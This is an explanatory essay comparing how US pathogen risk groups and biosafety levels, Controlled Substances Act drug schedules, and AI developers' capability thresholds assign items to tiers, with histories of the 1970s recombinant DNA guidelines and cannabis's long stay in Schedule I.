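# Lessons from pathogen and drug classification for assigning AI capability tiers

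## How tiers for pathogens, drugs and AI models work

A tier system sorts dangerous things into a few classes and attaches a fixed set of duties to each class. Governments have sorted disease-causing microbes this way since 1969 and drugs since 1970. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have sorted their own products similarly, and some of them copied the biosafety scheme. A laboratory manager or pharmacist doesn't have to work out how dangerous each item is, because someone has already classified it. But if the classification is wrong, everyone who handles the item has the wrong duties until somebody corrects it.

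Anyone who designs a tier system has to settle what it sorts, by which criteria, where an unknown item starts, who decides, and what evidence moves an item between tiers. Other answers were always possible, though long use makes the existing ones look natural. In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, the legal scholars Lawrence and Pozen (2026) propose taking the power to classify drugs away from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) entirely and creating new classes for nonmedical use.

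### Pathogens: risk groups and biosafety levels

A *risk group* is one of four classes of pathogen, set by how severe a disease the microbe causes, how it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The standard American version is in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA (April 2024). Group 1 microbes cause no disease in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat, such as measles. Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist, such as tuberculosis. Group 4 microbes cause equally grave disease for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*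 also accounts for spread: a group 3 microbe poses a high risk to the infected person but a low risk to the community, while a group 4 microbe poses a high risk to both.

NIH bases its risk groups on how a pathogen affects healthy adults. The groups don't account for pregnancy, existing illness or weak immunity, so a pathogen's group number can understate the danger to a particular worker.

Governments also disagree about how to classify some pathogens. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* found the American, European and Chinese lists mostly consistent, with some exceptions. NIH puts the anthrax bacterium in group 2, while the European Union puts it in group 3. China puts yellow fever virus in its most dangerous class, one step higher than NIH and the EU do. Each microbe is the same everywhere, so the differences must come from how officials weigh what they know about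 it.

A *biosafety level* (BSL) is one of four sets of laboratory practices and equipment. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* describes each level. At BSL-1, staff work at a bench in a room with controlled access, a sink, protective clothing and an autoclave (a steam steriliser). BSL-2 adds a physical containment device, typically a ventilated cabinet. BSL-3 adds self-closing double doors and sealed wall openings, and staff can make the room airtight for disinfection. At BSL-4, the whole room is airtight, staff wear positive-pressure suits and leave through a chemical shower, and filters clean the air entering and leaving the room.

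A biosafety level (BSL) depends on both the microbe and the work a laboratory plans to do with it, whereas a risk group classifies only the microbe. Because both scales run from 1 to 4, people tend to infer one from the other. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this a misconception in the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, and the University of Illinois tells its researchers that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. Dengue virus, for example, is in Risk Group 2, and a laboratory may grow it in culture at BSL-2, but NIH recommends a higher level for injecting it into animals or studying how it passes between them. HIV is in Risk Group 3, yet NIH recommends BSL-2 for handling blood-contaminated clinical specimens.

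Strains of the same pathogen can also be in different groups. Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, is in group 4, but its vaccine strain is in group 2. NIH allows lower containment for a strain shown to have irreversibly lost known virulence factors, and asks laboratories to consider higher containment for any strain known to be more hazardous than its parent.

The decision is made mostly at the institution doing the research. The lead investigator makes a first assessment from the risk group, then considers the procedure, the quantity, the route of spread and many other factors. For most of the experiments that need approval in advance, the institution's biosafety committee must approve both the assessment and the containment level; a few also need approval from NIH. NIH acknowledges that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process." The other main American document, *Biosafety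 in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, is purely advisory. The NIH guidelines have more force because they are tied to funding. An institution that takes NIH funds for this kind of work must follow them even in projects that somebody else pays for, and NIH can suspend or end the funding if it does not.

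Florida State University's *Risk Groups and Associated Agents from the NIH Guidelines* reproduces the NIH rule that a microbe absent from groups 2, 3 and 4 does not automatically belong in group 1. Someone has to assess it by its known and potential properties and its relation to microbes already on the list. Group 4, the highest, also includes haemorrhagic fever viruses "as yet undefined." For organisms built from several sources, NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

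On 19 August 2026, NIH released a draft that, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, will replace the current guidelines once final. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the draft would widen the scope to all biohazards and lighten the rules for low-risk research.

### Drugs: the five schedules

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts controlled drugs into five *schedules*, of which Schedule I is the strictest. To place a drug in a schedule by the ordinary route, officials must make three findings: its potential for abuse, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and either its safety (for Schedule I) or the dependence it may cause (for the other schedules). The criteria below come from the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024).

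| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Severe dependence possible | Cocaine |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
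| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited relative to III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited relative to IV | Medicines with a little codeine |

Nearly every duty and penalty in the Act depends on a drug's schedule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) explains. Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, but Schedule I drugs are legal only in approved research. Prison terms also depend on the schedule. Where no mandatory minimum applies, the basic maximum for trafficking is twenty years for Schedules I and II, ten for III, five for IV and one for V.

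Heroin and cocaine both have a high potential for abuse, but the law treats them differently because cocaine has an accepted medical use. The legal scholar Alex Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, points out that Congress never defined "accepted medical use" or "potential for abuse", and never explained what to do when the findings conflict. For example, a drug with a low potential for abuse but no accepted medical use fits none of the rows in the table. The DEA holds that any drug that warrants control and lacks an accepted medical use belongs in Schedule I, however mild it is. The finding on medical use can therefore outweigh the other two, even though it depends on what doctors have established rather than on how much harm the drug does.

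Behind the three findings stand eight factors that officials must consider:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence on its pharmacological effect
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- its history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
- its liability to cause dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

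Congress split drug scheduling decisions between two departments. Early drafts of the law gave the Attorney General sole power over scheduling, as Mason Marks (2025) recounts in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, but the version that passed required the Attorney General to follow the scientific and medical recommendations of the health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Attorney General has since delegated the work to the DEA. The DEA, HHS or any interested party by petition can start the process. Before proposing to control a drug or remove its controls, the DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares. The DEA must accept HHS's scientific and medical conclusions, and it cannot control a drug if HHS recommends against control. Otherwise, the DEA weighs all the evidence, makes the findings,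 offers a hearing and issues the rule. Congress can also bypass this process and change a drug's schedule by passing a law, with no findings required.

The weak point is deciding which questions count as scientific. For decades this hardly mattered, because HHS applied the DEA's definitions of the criteria. An early study that Kreit cites found that through 1972 the health department had not refused any Justice Department request to control a drug. Then in 2023 HHS reviewed cannabis and dropped the DEA's definitions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles disputes between agencies, had to step in, and accounts of the result differ. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) reports that the office sided with the DEA. In Kreit's account, the Attorney General took the office's advice, adopted the HHS definitions and proposed a move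 to Schedule III without the DEA's signature. Both may be right, since the office may have sided with the DEA on who has the final say and with HHS on what "accepted medical use" means.

By default, the Act does not cover a drug that no official has considered, but there are two notable exceptions. First, prosecutors can treat an unlisted chemical as a Schedule I drug if it qualifies as an analogue of a substance in Schedule I or II and its maker intends it for human consumption. Second, if the Attorney General finds an imminent hazard to the public, he or she can issue a temporary order placing an unlisted substance in Schedule I after thirty days' notice. The Attorney General need consider only three of the eight factors (the pattern of abuse, its scope, and the risk to public health) and must consider comments from HHS but need not follow them. The order lapses after two years but can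 be extended once, by up to a year.

### AI models: capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a specified ability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. The developer tests a new model for the ability and, if the model has it, adds protections such as tighter security against theft or filters on dangerous requests. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels, and OpenAI has its own tiers.

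### Defaults, errors and ratchets

A *default* is the tier an item occupies while the evidence about it is unsettled. A newly invented drug is usually left unscheduled, which is a lenient default. A newly discovered haemorrhagic fever virus goes into Risk Group 4, which is a *conservative default*, one that places uncertain cases in the stricter tier. Both seem reasonable, because most of the many compounds chemists can make will never reach a user, while a laboratory that underestimates a haemorrhagic fever virus may be unable to undo the harm.

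*Over-classification* means placing something in a stricter tier than its true hazard warrants. In 1985 the government temporarily listed two chemical relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. The listing expired in 1986, and the DEA later determined that the two were "essentially inactive, with no evidence of abuse potential." The notice removing the expired entry from the federal regulations dates from 2010, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some states have kept their own controls. *Under-classification* is the opposite error, as when a potent new opioid is not in the schedules because nobody has listed it yet.

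It is often hard to tell whether a pathogen is over-classified or under-classified, because experts disagree about how hazardous it is. The EU puts anthrax in a higher risk group than NIH does, so either the EU over-classifies it or NIH under-classifies it. The NIH list puts the bacterium that causes scrub typhus in Risk Group 3, but *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* argues for moving it down to Risk Group 2.

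A *ratchet* is a feature of a tier system that makes movement in one direction easier than movement back. Schedule I has a ratchet because placing a drug there makes it harder to gather the evidence that could move it out. To find that a drug has an accepted medical use, the DEA has wanted controlled clinical trials of the kind the FDA requires before approving a medicine. But a scientist who wants to run such a trial on a Schedule I drug needs a special DEA registration, must meet stricter security and reporting rules, and may struggle to recruit volunteers because of the drug's label. Time limits counteract ratchets because a temporary listing ends unless officials complete the full process, which puts the burden of gathering evidence on those who want to keep the control.

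Ratchets can also keep an item in a tier that is too lenient. A *sticky downgrade* is a move to a more lenient tier that stays in force after evidence turns against it. For example, if the DEA moved a sedative from Schedule II to Schedule IV based on early trials and hospitals then began to see severe dependence, the sedative would keep its Schedule IV rules until the ordinary scheduling process was complete, which can take years. The DEA couldn't use temporary scheduling instead, because that applies only to substances that don't already have a schedule.

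*Reclassification* moves an item between tiers, whereas rewriting the tiers changes what they mean or require and can shift many items at once. The cannabis proposal did some of both. HHS based its recommendation of Schedule III largely on a new test for accepted medical use, not on any change in the plant. If the courts uphold that test, other Schedule I drugs could be reclassified under it too.

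On the five design points, the three systems compare as follows.

| | Pathogens (US) | Drugs (US) | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | Microbes, sometimes by strain; laboratories assess each experiment separately | Substances, singly or by chemical class | Individual models |
| Criteria | Severity, spread, available treatment or prevention | Abuse potential, accepted medical use, safety or dependence | Described dangerous abilities |
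| Where unknown cases start | No automatic group; group 4 for undefined haemorrhagic fever viruses | Outside the Act, with exceptions for analogues and emergencies | Depends on the developer's policy |
| Who decides | NIH sets the groups; investigators and local committees set most containment | DEA, bound by HHS on science; or Congress | Mainly the developer |
| What evidence moves an item | Data on virulence, transmission and treatment | HHS evaluation and hearing record; for medical use, the DEA has wanted controlled trials | Tests of the model and expert judgement |

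## 1969 to 1983: the first pathogen classes and the relaxation of recombinant DNA rules

CDC published the first American pathogen classes in 1969 in the booklet *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which it revised in 1974. An etiologic agent is a microbe that causes disease. Class 1 held agents of "no or minimal hazard". Class 2 held those of "ordinary potential hazard", including the bacteria that cause typhoid and cholera. Classes 3 and 4 held microbes that needed progressively stricter containment. When CDC and NIH wrote the first edition of their joint biosafety manual in the 1980s, they kept the four-class format for the biosafety levels. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) reprints that manual.

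Loyola University Chicago's *Institutional Biosafety Reviewable Agents* lists class 5 as animal disease organisms forbidden entry to the country. The higher number therefore indicated an import ban, not a greater danger to people than class 4.

### Counting infections without counting workers

The evidence available for classifying microbes was mostly counts of infected laboratory workers. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike summarised 222 viral infections, 21 of them fatal. Two years later they surveyed 5,000 laboratories and gathered 1,342 cases, only a third of which had been published. Pike added 641 more in 1965 and brought the total to 3,921 in 1976, two years after CDC revised its classification booklet. More than four-fifths of those cases could not be traced to a known accident.

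CDC couldn't use the surveys to compare the danger of two microbes, because they didn't record how many people handled each one or how often. The National Research Council's *Descriptive Epidemiology of Occupational Infections of Laboratory Workers* (1989) acknowledged that the precise incidence of laboratory infections was still unknown. Brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people catch from livestock, topped Pike's list. But many of those workers caught it when it was common, so laboratories received many infected samples. The United States had more than 6,000 human cases in 1947. By 1963 the total had dropped to 407, and investigators traced only one of those cases to a laboratory.

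A low count of infections can also mislead. The Council found only two documented laboratory infections in almost a century of work with rabies virus. Ranking microbes by case counts would have put the virus near the bottom, although rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it.

A few studies did report infection rates. A 1974 survey of Danish clinical chemistry laboratories found 2.3 cases of hepatitis a year per 1,000 employees, seven times the rate in the general population. Evidence about the risk to the public was somewhat reassuring. CDC recorded 109 infections among its laboratory workers between 1947 and 1973 and no secondary cases among their families or other contacts.

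The classes were also coarse. In 1976 an NIH committee that wanted to use them for a different purpose complained that class 2 mixed microbes of very different virulence, and asked CDC to help split it into low and moderate groups. Classifying a microbe also didn't guarantee that laboratories would use the matching safeguards, even at CDC, which had published the list. CDC's *Report on Biosafety at the Center for Disease Control* (1977) gives the findings of a task force that inspected the agency's laboratories after two employees died of Rocky Mountain spotted fever. Most laboratories in the virology building were fit only for class 2 work, yet staff there handled class 3 viruses and possibly class 4 ones. All but two of the building's safety cabinets had an airflow below 50 feet a minute, when the standard was 75. To save energy, managers shut the airflow off at around 4:30 in the afternoon,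 sometimes while people were still working.

### A hazard nobody had observed

Officials had a harder problem with recombinant DNA because there were no infections to count. The technique dates from 1972. A researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), splices in DNA from another organism and returns the plasmid to a bacterium, which copies the new piece each time it divides. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

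The worry about recombinant DNA started with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH for most of this period, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing in 1971 to join SV40 genes to bacterial ones. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the combined DNA might end up in a bacterium that lives in people's intestines. Berg postponed that part of the work.

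In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference.

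About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg had chosen the invitees. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one expert panel which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted that they had probably all had too little experience. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves without the public, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

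On the last morning, participants voted overwhelmingly for the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Participants wanted containment to match each experiment's "perceived hypothetical risk" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

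### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment levels (P1 to P4), which described the laboratory, with biological containment levels (EK1 to EK3), which described how poorly the host bacterium and the DNA it carried would survive outside the laboratory.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital diagnostic laboratory |
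| P2 | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | A separate laboratory with inward airflow, and cabinets for any work likely to release droplets |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers, decontaminated air and waste, and airtight cabinets with glove ports |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with certain specified plasmids or bacterial viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which no more than 1 cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going in natural conditions |
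| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals |

The draft guidelines in NIH's *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set a minimum combination of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment for each type of permitted experiment. Putting animal-virus DNA into K-12 needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed yet, so in practice this work required a P4 laboratory, and the country had only a handful. The draft banned some experiments, including any use of DNA from microbes in CDC's classes 3, 4 and 5.

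The committee deliberately set the starting point high. Under the draft, "containment should be high at the start", and NIH should lower it only after a substantiated change in the assessed risk. At a public hearing in February 1976, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer gave the main reason for this: nobody can recall an organism that has escaped and is reproducing, whereas a country can stop making a harmful chemical such as DDT. The philosopher Daniel Callahan added that scientists had no moral duty to do this research but did have a duty to do no harm, so the benefit of the doubt should go to those who were worried.

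The biologist Donald Brown replied that the rules were in effect a moratorium. They required EK2 systems for much of the work on vertebrate DNA, and NIH had not yet certified any. Fredrickson had noticed in the Asilomar debates that the experiments scientists most wanted to restrict were the ones that could show whether the restrictions were necessary. To address this, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, proposed running the most worrying experiments first, under P4 conditions, and adjusting the guidelines to the results.

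NIH's draft did let individual projects qualify for a lower containment level, but it included no way to change the levels for everyone. If a researcher purified the desired DNA to 99%, containment could usually drop by one step, because there was less chance of copying a harmful gene by accident. If the researcher then characterised the copied DNA thoroughly and satisfied the funding agency that it was free of harmful genes, the work could move to P1 or P2 with an ordinary EK1 host.

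### How the requirements came down

Fredrickson thought that by early 1977 the guidelines clearly needed revision. He accepted part of the blame in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. NIH had promised frequent revisions without writing any procedure for them, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced. The Americans had written an extensive code, whereas British officials had started with minimum rules and developed them case by case.

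Some local governments acted in the meantime. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and handed the question to a review board whose members included a nurse, a community worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The historian Robin Scheffler considers such local rules an overlooked legacy of Asilomar, according to MIT's summary, *New article by Prof. Robin Scheffler*.

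The scientific case for relaxation took shape at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. According to the official account by Bernard Talbot of the NIH, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), the experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

Much of the evidence for this was old. NIH's 1976 draft had already cited studies in which people and calves swallowed very large doses of K-12 and the bacteria did not usually settle in the gut. Anderson and another British scientist had presented data at Asilomar indicating that K-12 posed little risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson's explanation is that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules hadn't consulted enough specialists in infection. If that's right, NIH could have set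 lower containment requirements in 1976 by asking more of the people who already knew the bacterium.

Changing the rules still took another eighteen months. NIH published a draft in September 1977, held a hearing, called extra meetings on viruses and plant pathogens, and published a second draft in July 1978. It mailed this draft to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that officials judged least hazardous.

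The new rules also gave the RAC a standing procedure for making changes. Anybody could propose a revision, which NIH published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee considered the comments in open session and voted on a recommendation, and a named NIH official made the final decision. The committee, which began as 14 scientists, now had 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From then until August 1982, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. Cannabis, which Congress had put in Schedule I in 1970, had no such regular review.

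The procedure could be slow for a long list of microbes. In June 1993 the president of a regional biosafety association asked NIH to update the guidelines' classification of microorganisms. NIH published proposals for comment four times, and the RAC did not recommend approval until June 1995.

The best-known experimental test of the hazard used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Wallace Rowe of NIH had told the 1976 hearing that the risks were real and needed testing. With Malcolm Martin and other colleagues, he put the complete polyoma genome into E. coli K-12 under maximum containment, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked whether the animals became infected. Opponents had sued in May 1977 to block the study, and a federal court ruled for the government in March 1978. In 1979 the team reported that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the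 mice. Injections of a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma genome did infect some, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

This experiment tested the risk directly, because the researchers put a complete, dangerous genome into the standard host, but it covered only one animal virus and one strain of bacterium. A negative result for polyoma doesn't show what would happen with a toxin gene, which could do harm without infecting anything.

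The rules for "shotgun" cloning show how far the requirements fell. In a shotgun experiment, a researcher cuts up an organism's DNA and inserts the pieces into bacteria more or less at random, so nobody knows in advance which genes a given bacterium will receive. Asilomar's panel on animal and plant DNA had put all such experiments in its highest hazard class. The 1976 guidelines required a special P3 laboratory and a specially weakened EK2 host for shotgun cloning of DNA from a mammal such as a mouse. The revision that took effect in January 1979 allowed the same work in a P2 laboratory. A year later NIH moved most K-12 experiments down to P1 with an ordinary EK1 host, and by 1982 it had exempted most of them from the guidelines, so they could go ahead under normal good practice.

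### Did the relaxation follow the evidence?

NIH's supporters defend its handling of the rules. Talbot wrote in 1983 that several lines of data indicated that scientists had "initially overestimated" the hazards. In *Innovation and biotechnology*, an editorial for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Smyth and Pavlovich credit the conference with basing the guidelines on the best science then available. Others think the rules were mistaken from the start, and that NIH should have regulated dangerous organisms, however scientists made them, rather than the recombinant DNA technique. *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that scientific bodies in many countries have examined whether the technique carries unique risks and have all concluded that it doesn't.

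The historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, however, argue that the Falmouth workshop answered a narrow question, whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen, and that NIH and many scientists then treated the answer as if it covered recombinant DNA in general. The workshop left open, for example, whether K-12 might pass new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut. Wright and Krimsky also point out that biologists and companies had reasons to want the rules relaxed. Biologists were competing to do the research and lobbied hard against a series of bills in Congress that would have regulated it, and companies were beginning to see products in it. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and Wright's book *Molecular Politics* treats Falmouth as a case study in how a technical controversy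 gets closed.

The dates support the critics. The RAC started redrafting the guidelines in January 1977, five months before Falmouth. NIH had already lowered containment across the board when the polyoma results appeared, and it did not propose a formal risk-assessment programme until April 1979. So the first and largest relaxation rested mainly on expert judgement about K-12, and the direct experiments could support only the later steps. NIH did have some evidence for the first relaxation, from feeding studies and from infection specialists who knew the bacterium well. But it had said that containment should be lowered only after a substantiated change in the assessed risk, and much of the change came from consulting different experts.

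The commercial part of the argument is harder to judge. Fredrickson records that NIH met both drug companies and environmentalists while settling the 1978 revision, and added procedural safeguards. Companies did benefit. By 1983, 51 of them had voluntarily registered biosafety committees with NIH, and NIH had approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. None of this shows whether NIH would have kept stricter rules if no company had been interested.

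Later experience supports the lower containment levels. By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard. The record from the following decades is stronger evidence than that from the 1970s. A year without incident at P3 might only mean that the containment worked, but decades of E. coli K-12 work without incident at the lowest containment level suggest that the work itself posed little risk.

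NIH didn't relax the rules for every experiment. In 1974, Berg's committee wanted to defer two kinds of experiment, one of which was giving bacteria new resistance to drugs. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists deliberate transfer of drug resistance among the experiments that need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they begin. We therefore can't tell from the safety record of K-12 what would have happened if NIH had also relaxed the rules for the more dangerous experiments.

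The record also cannot show that the caution of 1975 was foolish. Fredrickson argued in 1991 that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore the fact that none of the feared hazards appeared, because nobody at the conference could have known that they wouldn't. The record also has the same gap as Pike's surveys, because no American body kept a comprehensive count of laboratory infections. An epidemic would have drawn attention, but a few mild illnesses among technicians might not have. Two-thirds of the cases in the 1951 survey had not appeared in the scientific literature and were found only through a questionnaire.

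## 1970 to 2016: cannabis and MDMA in Schedule I

NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules less than three years after issuing them. Cannabis went into Schedule I in 1970 on a similar understanding that officials would review the decision once they knew more. It was still there in 2016, after the DEA had refused at least five petitions to move it.

### A placement meant to wait for studies

Before 1970, one federal statute covered opiates and cocaine, another covered cannabis, and a third let officials add stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens by regulation. The Controlled Substances Act merged these laws, as Kreit recounts. Congress wrote the first list of drugs for each schedule into the Act, so cannabis, heroin and LSD went into Schedule I without any official having to make the three statutory findings. In 1984 Congress also put the sedative methaqualone in Schedule I by statute, which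 the DEA could not have done because the FDA had approved the drug as a medicine.

Scientists objected to the plan before it became law. On 30 January 1970, eight members of a review committee at the Center for the Studies of Narcotics and Drug Abuse (1970) wrote to Congress that the Senate's bill sorted drugs mainly by medical usefulness and potential for abuse, when the more realistic criterion was danger to the user and to society. They called it an "absurd result" that cannabis was in the same schedule as heroin while amphetamine, which they ranked among the most dangerous abused drugs, was in Schedule III. They wanted the health department, not the Attorney General, to classify drugs. They also warned that a doctor would need a special licence to study cannabis, which the Attorney General could refuse on grounds vague enough to delay or block the work. Congress later made the health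 department's scientific findings binding, but it kept the special licence requirement.

Congress also asked the health department where cannabis belonged. Roger Egeberg, the assistant secretary for health and scientific affairs, replied on 14 August 1970. He noted that some people had questioned whether the plant caused severe dependence, and that there was "still a considerable void in our knowledge" of it. He recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". The Attorney General could reschedule it under the new law if the studies justified doing so.

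Only the letter stated the reason for this conservative default and what would end it. Egeberg didn't name the studies or give a date, and Congress put no expiry or compulsory review of the placement into the Act. His uncertainty was about dependence, but the DEA would later keep cannabis in Schedule I mainly because it lacked an accepted medical use, which no study of dependence could settle.

The Act created a commission to study cannabis, under Raymond Shafer, a former governor of Pennsylvania. The commission ordered more than 50 projects and published its findings in March 1972 as *A Signal of Misunderstanding*. Its national survey indicated that 24 million Americans had tried cannabis and at least 8.3 million were current users. The commissioners thought the public was alarmed because users had become visible in the middle class, many people believed the drug threatened health and morality,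 and it had come to symbolise wider social conflicts. They recommended discouraging use but no longer treating possession for personal use as a crime. President Nixon rejected the advice. Even a sympathetic Attorney General could not have used it to move cannabis out of Schedule I, because it concerned criminal penalties and was not a finding that cannabis had an accepted medical use.

### The 22-year petition

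The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned the government in 1972 to move cannabis out of Schedule I. The case went before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, five times and ended in 1994.

A 1977 ruling limited what the petitioners could win. The United States belongs to the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that obliges its members to control cannabis, and the court held that only Schedules I and II would satisfy the treaty's rules on trade permits, quotas and record-keeping. Drugs in both schedules have a high potential for abuse, so the remaining dispute was whether cannabis had a "currently accepted medical use".

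Francis Young, a DEA administrative law judge, heard the evidence in 1987 and 1988. His role was to recommend a decision, which the head of the agency could reject. In September 1988 he recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II. He found that a significant minority of doctors accepted it for nausea from chemotherapy and for muscle spasticity, though not for glaucoma, and he thought the law could not reasonably require more than that. He thought the DEA was judging whether doctors should accept the drug, although the legal test was whether they already did. He also found no documented death from cannabis in the medical literature.

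Young's reading had some support in the Act's history. In 1970 two officials from the DEA's predecessor agency told Congress that the medical profession would decide which drugs had a medical use. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit quoted this testimony in *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987), but gave it little weight because nothing showed that Congress had agreed.

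John Lawn, the DEA's administrator, rejected Young's recommendation in December 1989 and called Young's standard "preposterous". Lawn relied on eight criteria that the DEA had published for MDMA in February 1988, seventeen days after the evidence in the cannabis case closed. They included knowledge of the drug's chemistry, scientifically designed trials, general availability, recognition in medical reference works, and use by a substantial share of doctors.

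The D.C. Circuit accepted most of this in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991). The judges thought it reasonable to prefer scientific evidence to doctors' testimony, and courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. But the judges were "hard-pressed to understand" how any Schedule I drug could be generally available or in general use, since the schedule exists partly to keep doctors from obtaining such drugs easily. They had a similar doubt about reference works, because these may leave out a drug that few doctors prescribe. They sent the case back to the agency for an explanation.

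A new administrator, Robert Bonner, answered in March 1992 with a shorter test. For a drug to have an accepted medical use, all five of these statements had to be true:

- its chemistry is known and reproducible
- there are adequate safety studies
- adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works
- qualified experts accept it
- the scientific evidence is widely available.

Bonner found that cannabis met none of the criteria for accepted medical use. He also told the court that Lawn hadn't relied on general availability or widespread use, and that cannabis was missing from reference works because its chemistry was not reproducible. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (1994), the D.C. Circuit accepted his explanation and upheld the DEA's refusal to reschedule cannabis. It would not reconsider what "accepted medical use" meant because it had approved the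 DEA's reading in 1991.

### Four more refusals

Jon Gettman, who petitioned in July 1995, avoided the question of medical use and argued only that cannabis lacked the abuse potential for Schedule I or II. The DEA's *Notice of Denial of Petition* (2001) records that the agency took until December 1997 to ask the health department for an evaluation. The department replied in January 2001, and the DEA refused the petition in March. The DEA said that Gettman was wrong about abuse potential, and that it would have refused even if he had been right, because cannabis still had no accepted medical use.

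In its finding on abuse, the DEA gave great weight to how many people took a drug "on their own initiative", meaning without medical advice. Cannabis was bound to score high because it was the most widely used illegal drug in the country. In 2001 the health department cited a survey in which 11.2 million of the 14.8 million Americans who used illicit drugs monthly used cannabis. But doctors could not prescribe a Schedule I drug, so almost everyone who took cannabis did so on their own initiative. Placing cannabis in Schedule I therefore helped produce the evidence for keeping it there. The department's reason for counting users was that frequent use can lead people to fail at work or take physical risks even if the drug causes little dependence.

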